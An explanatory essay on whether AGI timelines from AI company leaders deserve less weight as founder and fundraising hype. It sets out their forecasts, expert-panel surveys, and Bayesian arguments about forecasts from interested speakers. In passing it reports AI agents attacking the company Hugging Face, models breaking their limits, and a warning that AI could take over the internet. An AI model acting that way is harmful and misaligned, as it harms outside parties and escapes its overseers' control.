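# Discounting AI company leaders' AGI timelines as founder and fundraising hype

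## What AI company leaders predicted, and how far others disagreed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. For years, the founders and chief executives of the companies that build the most capable AI models have predicted that AGI is close, often only a few years off. They also raise very large sums from investors, which is easier when people believe AGI is near. Many academics, economists and journalists have therefore given the forecasts little or no weight. Some compare them with Elon Musk's promises of self-driving cars, or with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors.

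Dismissing these timelines as hype is an interest-based discount, in which the listener gives a forecast less weight (a partial discount) or none (a full discount) because the speaker gains if people believe it. Judging either kind requires knowing what the leaders forecast, and their forecasts vary more than "AGI soon" suggests.

Five people made most of the forecasts in dispute. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Elon Musk leads xAI and Tesla. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and ran it for years. He has since become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, a change announced in August 2026, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

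### Why the definition matters

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out, such a system has to handle many kinds of work without a person directing each step. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), the 2023 version of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft instead tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, and in April 2026 the two companies stopped making OpenAI's payments depend on AGI.

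The other leaders each use their own definition. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Hassabis means a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, and he has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Brockman's definition is less demanding. He told an interviewer in spring 2026, as R&D World reported, that AGI would still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at some easy ones, but would manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, used an even less demanding definition and said that AGI had already arrived. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

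These differences in definition can matter more than the differences in dates. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Seven weeks later, Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. It is hard to believe that the two men disagreed that much about what current models can do, and much of the gap probably comes from how they define AGI. Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the Astra launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied to another declaration from Huang that month with a ten-point definition, of which he thought Astra met one or two points. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang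 declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) also quoted his complaint that declaring victory without a definition "muddies the waters". His complaint is fair and applies to forecasts too, because almost no outcome can prove a forecaster wrong if he never specifies what would count as AGI.

### The forecasts and how they changed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, collected many of the leaders' statements from 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on a later interview Altman gave to the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* and Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026) covered his remarks around a summit in India. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported what he told TIME in August 2026, and Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026)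 covered his appearance at an Amazon conference on December 1. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traced how Hassabis revised his prediction.

| Leader and date | Claim | Bar | Stated uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Dec 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by end of 2025, than all people by 2027 or 2028, than all combined by 2030 | Human intelligence, single and then pooled | "Increasingly likely"; "maybe"; about 100% | Forecasting Research Institute |
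| Musk, Aug 2025 | Agreed that AI and robots will replace all jobs by 2030 | All jobs | "About right" | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Amodei, Jan 2025 | Such systems by 2026 or 2027 | "Better than almost all humans at almost all things" | A two-year range | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "Likely", on that condition | Amodei |
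| Altman, Jan 2025 | AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | None given | "Probably" | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Altman, Sept 2025 | "Extraordinarily capable models" by 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | "Very surprised" if not | Fortune |
| Altman, Feb 2026 | Early superintelligence within a few years; by end of 2028, more intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | None given | To take seriously, though perhaps not exact | Евроком; Tech Newsday |
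| Altman, Aug 2026 | AGI before the end of 2026 | A system that he himself would call AGI | None reported | Infobae |
| Altman, Dec 2026 | Progress will speed up again in 2027 | No AGI date | None reported | Business Standard |
| Hassabis, Aug 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | All human cognitive capabilities | "Maybe"; possibly the lower end | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hassabis, Apr 2026 | AGI within five years | As above | Very likely | 澎湃新闻 |
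| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI in three to five years | As above | Give or take a year | 澎湃新闻 |
| Hassabis, Oct 2026 | AGI in two to three years | As above | The range only | Tom's Guide |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | "70 to 80% there"; AGI within a couple of years | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | "Extremely clear" | R&D World |
| Brockman, Sept 2026 | OpenAI has reached AGI | Personal judgement | Left users to decide about Astra | Fried |

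In 2025, the leaders' predicted dates were as much as ten years apart. Musk predicted that his first threshold would be reached at the end of that year, Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027 for his, Altman before January 2029, and Hassabis between 2030 and 2035. The predictions differed partly because the definitions did, since Musk's threshold was based on a single person and Hassabis's on the full set of human abilities. But Amodei and Hassabis were describing something fairly similar, and Hassabis's earliest date was still three years after Amodei's latest.

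The leaders also revised their forecasts in different directions. Hassabis was still giving five to ten years in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, but in October 2026 he predicted 2028 or 2029, which is earlier. Altman's date moved earlier too. Amodei's moved later. In June 2026 he gave a year or two, meaning roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028, which is about a year later than he had said in January 2025, although the newer statement is conditional and words the threshold differently. The table therefore shows that the leaders are not all repeating a single industry line. That does not clear them of hype, since their companies also differ in how badly they need outside money.

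Of the statements in the table, only Musk's from December 2024 includes a numerical probability, and it is close to certainty. Most of the hedges are words like "probably" and "maybe", which could mean 55% or 90%. The most recent public statements don't clarify the odds. Altman gave no AGI date in December 2026, and in a video for Anthropic's investor roadshow that November, Amodei made a forecast about medicine instead. He expected cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease to be "relics of the past" in under a decade, as Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reported.

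### The gap with the expert panel

The best available measure of the disagreement is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys every month. At launch its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include some company insiders, since 20 of the industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. As a group, the experts are less sceptical than the public, who predicted less progress than they did on 71% of the forecasts that the institute compared.

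Even so, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts in the panel's first three waves fell far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. On average, experts expected 23% of LEAP panelists to say in 2030 that this scenario fits best.

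The institute had first reported that figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question asked respondents to estimate what share of the panel would choose that scenario, not how likely it was. The institute corrected its text after readers criticized it. One of them, the blogger titotal, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question too, so nobody can work out from the 23% what the experts believed.

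Another weakness of the scenarios, raised by a commenter on titotal's post, is that even the "slow" one included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, which is a lot of progress for the lowest option. Respondents who expected less had no option that matched their view, and the choices may have biased answers toward faster progress.

A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked much more directly about AGI. In answers collected from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that at some time before 2100 more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. The median respondent in each group gave that an 80% chance. The middle half of the experts' conditional forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the experts'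 conditional probabilities gives an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These estimates are rough because the medians being multiplied may come from different people.

The panel's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Brockman's jagged AGI would fall well short of this, so the panel's 2050 and his "within the next couple years" hardly conflict. The definition explains less of the gap with Amodei and Hassabis. "Better than almost all humans at almost all things" is about as demanding as the panel's definition, and Amodei's date for it was more than twenty years earlier.

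The panel, rather than the leaders, could be wrong. In the same survey, experts forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. In 2025, fewer than a quarter of the experts had expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The panel could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about occupations, but these misses are a reason not to treat 2050 as a neutral baseline for judging the leaders' predictions.

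The panel also offers weak evidence against the idea that working in AI is enough to shorten someone's timeline. The institute compared forecasts between the expert groups 408 times and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of cases, close to the 5% expected by chance. As a group, industry people did not expect faster progress than economists. These results don't settle whether the leaders' motives affect their forecasts, because only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five big companies, and an employee has much less at stake in a public forecast than a founder does.

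### Lying, biased or wrong

People who call the forecasts hype may mean that the leaders are lying, that they are biased, or that AGI is far away. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A leader could predict AGI in three years without believing it and turn out to be right, or could make the same prediction sincerely and be off by decades.

Calling a leader a liar means saying that he does not believe his own date. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, came close to this in an interview for *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). He said companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", and he read their warnings about dangerous AI as a way to make everyone else dependent on them. Evidence for such a charge would have to show a gap between what leaders say in public and what they say in private or do with their money.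 According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. That does not show such a gap, because he could have believed everything he said.

A founder can sincerely believe a forecast and still be biased, having reached it partly because it suits him. Bias can also arise without a financial motive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies pursuing them. If such self-selection is the main cause of bias, the leaders as a group would be too optimistic even without any financial incentive. Either kind of bias would give a listener reason to expect AGI later than the leaders predict, but neither is enough to determine how many years later.

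A person can argue on technical grounds that AGI is far away, without mentioning anyone's motives. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a view about the method rather than the date, since another method might produce AGI sooner. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which builds large language models, similarly told reporters in early 2025 that scaling up such models would not lead to human-level AI.

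## The argument for discounting the forecasts

People were making the case for ignoring short AGI timelines well before ChatGPT existed. Jessica Taylor, who had worked as an AI safety researcher, published an early version in 2019 as *The AI Timelines Scam*. In December 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote a more careful one in an essay called *Is AI progress slowing down?* A blunter one appeared in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where readers objected that Benjamin Todd had opened his essay *The case for AGI by 2030* with the views of company heads. None of these writers set the argument out in steps, but together their texts amount to this:

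1. Company leaders gain when people believe that AGI is near.
2. People who gain from a belief tend to exaggerate in its favour.
3. Company leaders know little about the future of AI that other people don't.
4. So their forecasts deserve little weight.

The argument for ignoring the forecasts depends on the premise that company leaders have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive. A surgeon earns money from operations and may recommend too many of them, but patients still listen because the surgeon knows things they don't. If company leaders had a similar advantage, listeners would have to correct for their exaggeration rather than ignore them.

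### What the leaders gain

Taylor argued that near dates attract funding. She also described a fear that encourages it. In this story, DeepMind, China or somebody else will soon build AGI carelessly, so "we" have to build it first and plan in private so that the others don't get ideas. Anyone who accepts the story has a reason to hand over resources and stop asking questions. Her main example was an unnamed AI organization that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, which she found suspiciously soon. She was writing in 2019, so that meant by 2039, and the middle half of the expert panel's forecast now begins in that year.

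Commenters under Todd's essay made the same point about company heads in particular. One called them "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest timelines they can, because they compete for investment, and concluded that "it's their job to overhype".

The sums are large enough to tempt a leader to exaggerate. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so even a slight change in investors' expectations was worth billions to the company. But critics have not shown how much of that money depends on AGI dates, and investors may be paying for products that already sell. The critics would have more support for linking investment to the forecasts if valuations rose after a leader predicted an earlier date while sales remained as expected, or if investors gave the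 date as their reason for buying.

The argument would be weaker if investors ignored such forecasts or thought less of a company for making them. Todd guessed in the thread that OpenAI kept its 2029 revenue projections fairly modest partly because investors would not believe higher ones. If he was right, an extreme forecast can put investors off, and a leader who cared only about money would tone it down.

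### Whether people who gain exaggerate

The commenter who called company heads "outrageously motivated" said that nobody listens very seriously to crypto executives on the future of crypto, to tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco, or to Musk on the future of Tesla and SpaceX, and saw no reason to treat AI executives differently on AGI. Another commenter added that Musk had promised full self-driving within about a year in nearly every year since 2015.

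These cases resemble AGI forecasts to different degrees. Tobacco executives were talking about the harm from a product already on sale, so they could conceal facts they already had. A crypto executive is talking about an asset whose price rises when people believe him, which puts him in much the same position as a founder raising money. Musk was predicting when engineers would solve a hard technical problem, which is the closest match to an AGI forecast. Someone in the thread offered a friendlier comparison: a person could reasonably ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. The critics were not persuaded, because car makers also gain from exaggerating, for instance when governments decide what research to subsidize.

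Taylor's readers had already argued over the general principle in 2019. Their first complaint was about the word "scam", which one reader said let her slide between accusing people of lying and accusing them of unconscious bias. Taylor replied that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, was aware of his own lies, and that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its operator knows he is lying. She had a point about the listener's losses, but the difference does affect how much a forecast is worth, because a sincere but biased founder will usually change his date when the evidence changes enough, while a liar has no reason to.

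The same reader also objected that someone could use the method to write an equally persuasive essay "proving" a bias toward long timelines, or toward either American political party. Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay on the other side, but others thought they could see material for one. One reader argued that the many AI researchers who remember the "AI winters", when funding dried up after the field had promised too much, treat long timelines as the respectable view because they fear another collapse. That reader cited, among other examples, a December 2018 news story in which Hassabis, already running DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considered AGI nowhere close. Another reader pointed out that universities and think tanks profit from alarm, because governments need advice on a technology with great opportunities and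 great risks.

Some of Taylor's evidence was weaker than it looked. She had read hostile Twitter replies to Gary Marcus as a sign that the field punishes people who doubt short timelines. One of the researchers she quoted then told her she had taken him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus.

Nearly everyone who forecasts AI has some interest in the answer, so the critics' argument works only if company leaders exaggerate more than academics understate. Only a record of forecasts can show that, and neither side had one. Narayanan and colleagues called for a systematic analysis of ten years of predictions by prominent insiders, and the forum commenter who had compared AI executives with tobacco executives wondered whether anyone had collected the data.

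Such a record would confirm the premise if leaders' dates were too early more often, and by more, than those of equally informed people with nothing to sell. The same commenter said that off-the-record estimates from a company's workers and technicians would also be useful, though still biased. If employees privately gave much later dates than their chief executive did in public, that would be strong evidence of exaggeration. If they gave the same dates, shared optimism would explain the forecasts better than salesmanship.

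### What insiders know

The organization in Taylor's example said that many of its reasons for expecting AGI were secret, because publishing them would help others build it sooner. Outsiders cannot check a claim like that, so they have to decide whether to trust the speaker. Some of Taylor's readers defended the secrecy. One argued that a public debate about whether nuclear weapons were possible, held before anyone had built them, would have done real harm, so it made sense to keep quiet. Another proposed a compromise in which forecasters publish their full probability distribution and say what share of it rests on undisclosed reasons, though company leaders rarely publish even the distribution.

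Deferring to secret knowledge can also go badly wrong. One participant gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with cost savings that did not add up. Soviet planners assumed the Americans had a hidden use for it and built a copy. The participant thought if a hidden use had existed, the Soviets could probably have worked it out by asking what the Americans might know.

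Narayanan and colleagues did the most to argue that insiders have no great advantage. They accepted that company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else. But several companies are close to the state of the art, and some publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and methods, so others soon find out what one company learns in private. The researchers said the head start was "at most a few months", which they considered minor for a forecast three years ahead.

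For years, people inside the AI companies had hinted that outsiders would worry more if they knew what insiders knew. Narayanan and colleagues found that whistleblowers, when they came forward, were relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the whistleblowers revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures, but the whistleblowers revealed little about what the models could do.

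They also gave little weight to the companies' technical skill. They argued that universities have as much AI expertise as companies do, and that forecasting by extending a trend line takes little of it. The pace of AI also depends on whether bigger models make business sense and on what societies will tolerate, as self-driving car companies found when they needed to test on public roads. Engineers tend to overrate the technical part of such questions, which makes them overconfident.

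They were responding to a sudden change of tone in the industry. After years of assurances that ever larger models would keep improving, reports appeared in late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Leading figures such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, began to say that the age of scaling was over. Narayanan and colleagues took this as proof that insiders had no "crystal ball". They discounted the new pessimism as well as the old optimism, and warned that it was too early to declare scaling over.

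OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 shows both the value and the limits of inside information. The company said that the model, which it had not yet released, could solve about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved hardly any. That autumn, this was about the most useful fact for anyone wondering whether progress had stalled, and only people close to OpenAI knew it. But they had this advantage only briefly, as Narayanan and colleagues would have expected. The three had also written, using only public information, that the technique behind such models, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, could bring rapid gains in the short term.

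A head start matters more when the forecast is shorter. Three months is only a twelfth of a three-year forecast, which makes it easy to neglect, but it is between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's June 2026 forecast, which looked a year or two ahead. The argument from small head starts is therefore strongest against Hassabis's old range of five to ten years and weaker against nearer dates. It also assumes that companies release their best models quickly. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model every four to six weeks in June 2026. That suggests short delays, but a company could still keep a much stronger model to itself.

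Outsiders could measure that delay by comparing the date when a company first recorded a result internally with the date of release. A delay of a few months would support the premise, while a delay of a year or more would undermine it. A more direct test would compare the forecasts of insiders and well-informed outsiders on the same questions, with the same deadlines. If the insiders did no better on questions about the next six months, where their private knowledge should help most, there would be little reason to defer to them about 2030.

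### Partial or full discount

Narayanan and colleagues wanted journalists and policymakers to stop deferring altogether to insiders' predictions about the future of technology, especially its effects on society. They called these predictions "overconfident, self-serving, shifting, and conveniently vague". The first forum critic was still willing to treat executives' statements as "a weak data point".

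Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defended a partial discount. He conceded that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who end up running AI companies, and that they have an obvious motive to hype it. But he thought it counted in their favour that they see the next generation of models first and had been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress. He added to the car comparison that he would neither totally defer to the industry nor totally ignore it, and that his case for AGI by 2030 didn't rest on the leaders' forecasts.

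His critics asked why, in that case, he had put those forecasts at the top. One pointed out that Todd gave little weight to a large survey of AI researchers, on the grounds that publishing research and forecasting are different skills, and asked why the same objection did not apply to chief executives. Todd could reply that in 2023 the researchers expected AI to be unable to write simple Python programs until 2025, though it could probably already write them. That is a fair reason to give the researchers' forecasts less weight, but it doesn't show that executives forecast well. One participant in the thread thought that Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past.

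Todd had a financial interest too. When another participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, Todd answered that his investments already exposed him heavily to them. A strict discount for financial interest would therefore apply to him and to anyone else who puts money behind a belief. That is awkward, because willingness to risk money is normally a reason to take a forecaster more seriously.

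Todd's claim about who had been most right matters more than the rest of the exchange. It cannot be true of every leader and every forecast, and it needs checking against their dated predictions. But it fits what at least one participant in the 2019 discussion wrote six years later. This person admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects, and said the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that most people underrated AI. Perhaps "AGI" was the wrong word for what they saw coming. Anyone who fully discounted the forecasts in 2019 would have rejected a correct claim about the direction of progress along with the dubious dates.

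The critics did not treat the argument as proof that AGI is distant. Taylor said she was not claiming the opposite of whatever business believed, and Narayanan and colleagues said it was impossible to predict whether progress would slow.

### Warnings of danger as marketing

In the forum exchange about tobacco, one participant said that people might have believed tobacco executives who called their own products very harmful. The critic agreed and promised to listen "intently" to any chief executive who kept making statements against the company's interest. By that standard, AI leaders who warn that their own products could kill people should gain credibility, but in 2026 many critics argued that these warnings were also marketing.

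The timing of the companies' warnings invited suspicion. In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, in the same fortnight, both also published papers calling for a global slowdown and released new flagship models. The papers dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. They also included forecasts, with Anthropic considering it plausible but uncertain and OpenAI predicting it by March 2028.

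Critics attributed different motives to the companies. Marcus told Daily Sabah that the talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public that had turned against AI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, thought the warnings worked on investors. In a discussion reported in 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), she argued that each story of a model breaking its limits also shows how capable the model is, since nobody fears losing control of a weak one. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as its part in killing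 people in war.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, because a warning frightening enough to bring on strict regulation is unlikely to calm the public. Sacks's account would need evidence that the rules a company asks for would burden its rivals more than itself. Korosec's would need evidence that share prices or private valuations rise when a company reports a dangerous model.

The most defensible version of the argument doesn't depend on the leaders' motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, wrote that the warnings can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not", because an AI that could end civilization could surely handle a customer's email. Korosec likewise thought that many of the people giving the warnings were really worried. If they are right, a warning deserves no extra credit for going against the speaker's interest, but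 it should still count about as much as an optimistic forecast from the same person. Critics who treat both optimistic and frightening forecasts as hype should explain what a leader who sincerely expected AGI soon would say instead, because otherwise nothing a leader says could count as evidence against the charge.

Some of the evidence does not fit the marketing account well. OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority with power to limit the growth of AI capabilities, so the 2026 share listings cannot explain where the warnings came from, though they may explain how loud the warnings became. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, thought resigning set Coxon apart from executives who talk about risk and stay. Coxon insisted that the people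 building AI believe their warnings and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Ha's colleague Sean O'Kane found the year's accidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, too messy to be publicity. It looked to him as if the companies did not fully understand their own models.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, disclosed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors filled 93 of its 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The disclosure is weak evidence either way, even though it appears to go against the company's interest. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the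 University of Florida, told CBS News that they commonly list a great many (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Saying that AI "could" pose an existential risk also doesn't commit the company to a probability or a date.

The founders' letter in the same prospectus comes closer to what Serazio described. In it the founders told prospective shareholders that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. This makes the danger part of the reason to buy. Investors were not deterred, and the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. That doesn't show whether the warnings raised the price or whether buyers skipped the 93 pages and looked at the sales figures.

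The day before trading began, The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported an attack from people who take the warnings seriously. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that its leaders publicly warn of self-improving AI that could cause human extinction within a decade, while privately "boasting to prospective investors" that such AI is their competitive advantage. If his account is accurate, it supports a serious charge of hypocrisy but fits poorly with the charge of hype, because the leaders are telling the public and investors the same thing about timing.

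Amodei repeated his warnings after the shares began trading, and promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. If the warnings had been only a way to sell that offering, he could have dropped them by then. But a listed company still has a share price to support, and it loses no revenue by promising to go slowly until it has a profitable model ready and holds it back. A more recent warning may be a better test. In September 2026, Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That puts the capability between March and September 2027, soon enough for people who heard the warning to see whether he was exaggerating.

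## How much a speaker's interest should lower the weight of a forecast

Critics who say that the leaders' forecasts deserve little weight rarely say how little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work it out. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

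The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing a statement if it is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if it is false.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then the head of an AI company announces that AGI will arrive by 2030. If leaders would say this 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 20%. If they would say it 90% of the time when it is true but 60% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Her odds rise to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. If they would say it only 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3 and she moves to 43%.

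| Leaders say "soon" if AGI is near | Leaders say "soon" if it is not | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | Listener's belief after "soon" | Listener's belief after a later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 22% | 2% |

These percentages are invented, and better ones could come only from the leaders' record. But they show that a speaker's financial interest matters only if it makes him say "soon" when AGI is not near. A founder who stands to gain billions can still be worth hearing if he would have kept quiet, or named a later date, had his research gone badly.

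The first row is a full discount, which returns the listener to the 20% her other evidence supports and gives her no reason to drop to 10%. Critics often say that a company facing bankruptcy would call AGI close whatever its leaders believed. Even if that is entirely true, it only lowers the ratio to 1.

A short forecast would lower her estimate below 20% only if the ratio were less than 1, meaning that leaders said "soon" more often when AGI was far away than when it was near. This could happen if companies hyped hardest when their research had stalled. If leaders said "soon" 60% of the time when AGI was near and 90% of the time when it wasn't, a short forecast would lower her estimate to 14%. But someone who believes this needs evidence of that pattern, not just evidence that leaders have a motive to hype.

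The listener's 20% may already partly reflect years of hearing such forecasts, directly or through journalists and friends. If so, discounting them fully means removing their earlier influence too, and she may end up below 20%. She would then be relying only on her other evidence, rather than treating the hype as a sign that AGI is distant.

### Five leaders with one incentive

The same forecast from five leaders seems to be much stronger evidence than a forecast from one. If each statement had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the five were independent, their combined ratio would be about 7.6, enough to raise a listener's confidence in the forecast from 20% to about 65%.

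Now suppose the leaders always say the same thing. If AGI is far off, there is a 60% chance that investors are rewarding short timelines, in which case all five leaders announce one. If AGI is near, there is a 90% chance that all five say so. Once the listener has heard the first leader, she knows what the other four will say whether or not it is true, so she should stay at 27%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the general rule in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between specialists who disagree. In one of his examples, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if he is quite reliable. Goldman showed that the same holds for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru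 is right. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

A second speaker adds evidence if he might have caught the first one's mistake, either by running his own experiment or by looking hard for faults in the first speaker's reasons. Company leaders partly meet this condition. Each company trains its own models and sees its own failures, and in 2025 the leaders' dates were as much as ten years apart, so they weren't all repeating one person's forecast. But they also watch the same published results and compete for the same investors, so forecasts from five leaders are stronger evidence than a forecast from one, but much weaker than five independent forecasts.

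If many academics doubt short timelines because they all remember the AI winters, their number is also weak evidence. Goldman thought this kind of dependence between opinions was widespread within a field. He also warned that a whole research community may habitually overstate its evidence because it needs funding, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect.

### Why a late date tells the listener more

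In the last row of the table, a leader says "soon" 99% of the time when AGI is near and 90% of the time when it isn't. Hearing him say "soon" raises the listener's estimate of the chance that AGI is near only from 20% to 22%. But if he gives a later date, which he would do 1% of the time when AGI is near and 10% of the time when it isn't, her estimate falls to 2%. He has an interest in giving an early date, so when he gives a late one, it is usually because he has seen something that outweighs that interest.

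By this reasoning, Hassabis's 2025 forecast of five to ten years was more informative than the shorter forecasts others were making at the time. How much more depends on how strongly he was tempted to give a shorter one. Google could pay for DeepMind's research out of its own profits, so he had less need than Altman or Amodei to impress investors, and his caution was less surprising than theirs would have been. A late date can also serve a company's interests, for example if it wants to seem sober or delay regulation. The listener therefore has to consider whether an early or a late date would have served the speaker when he made the forecast.

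### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the difference with job applicants. If an employer asks them whether they are good workers, they will all say yes. The employer can learn something from a college degree, because getting one is harder for some people than for others. A forecast in an interview is close to cheap talk, while a company's spending on data centres might be a costly signal.

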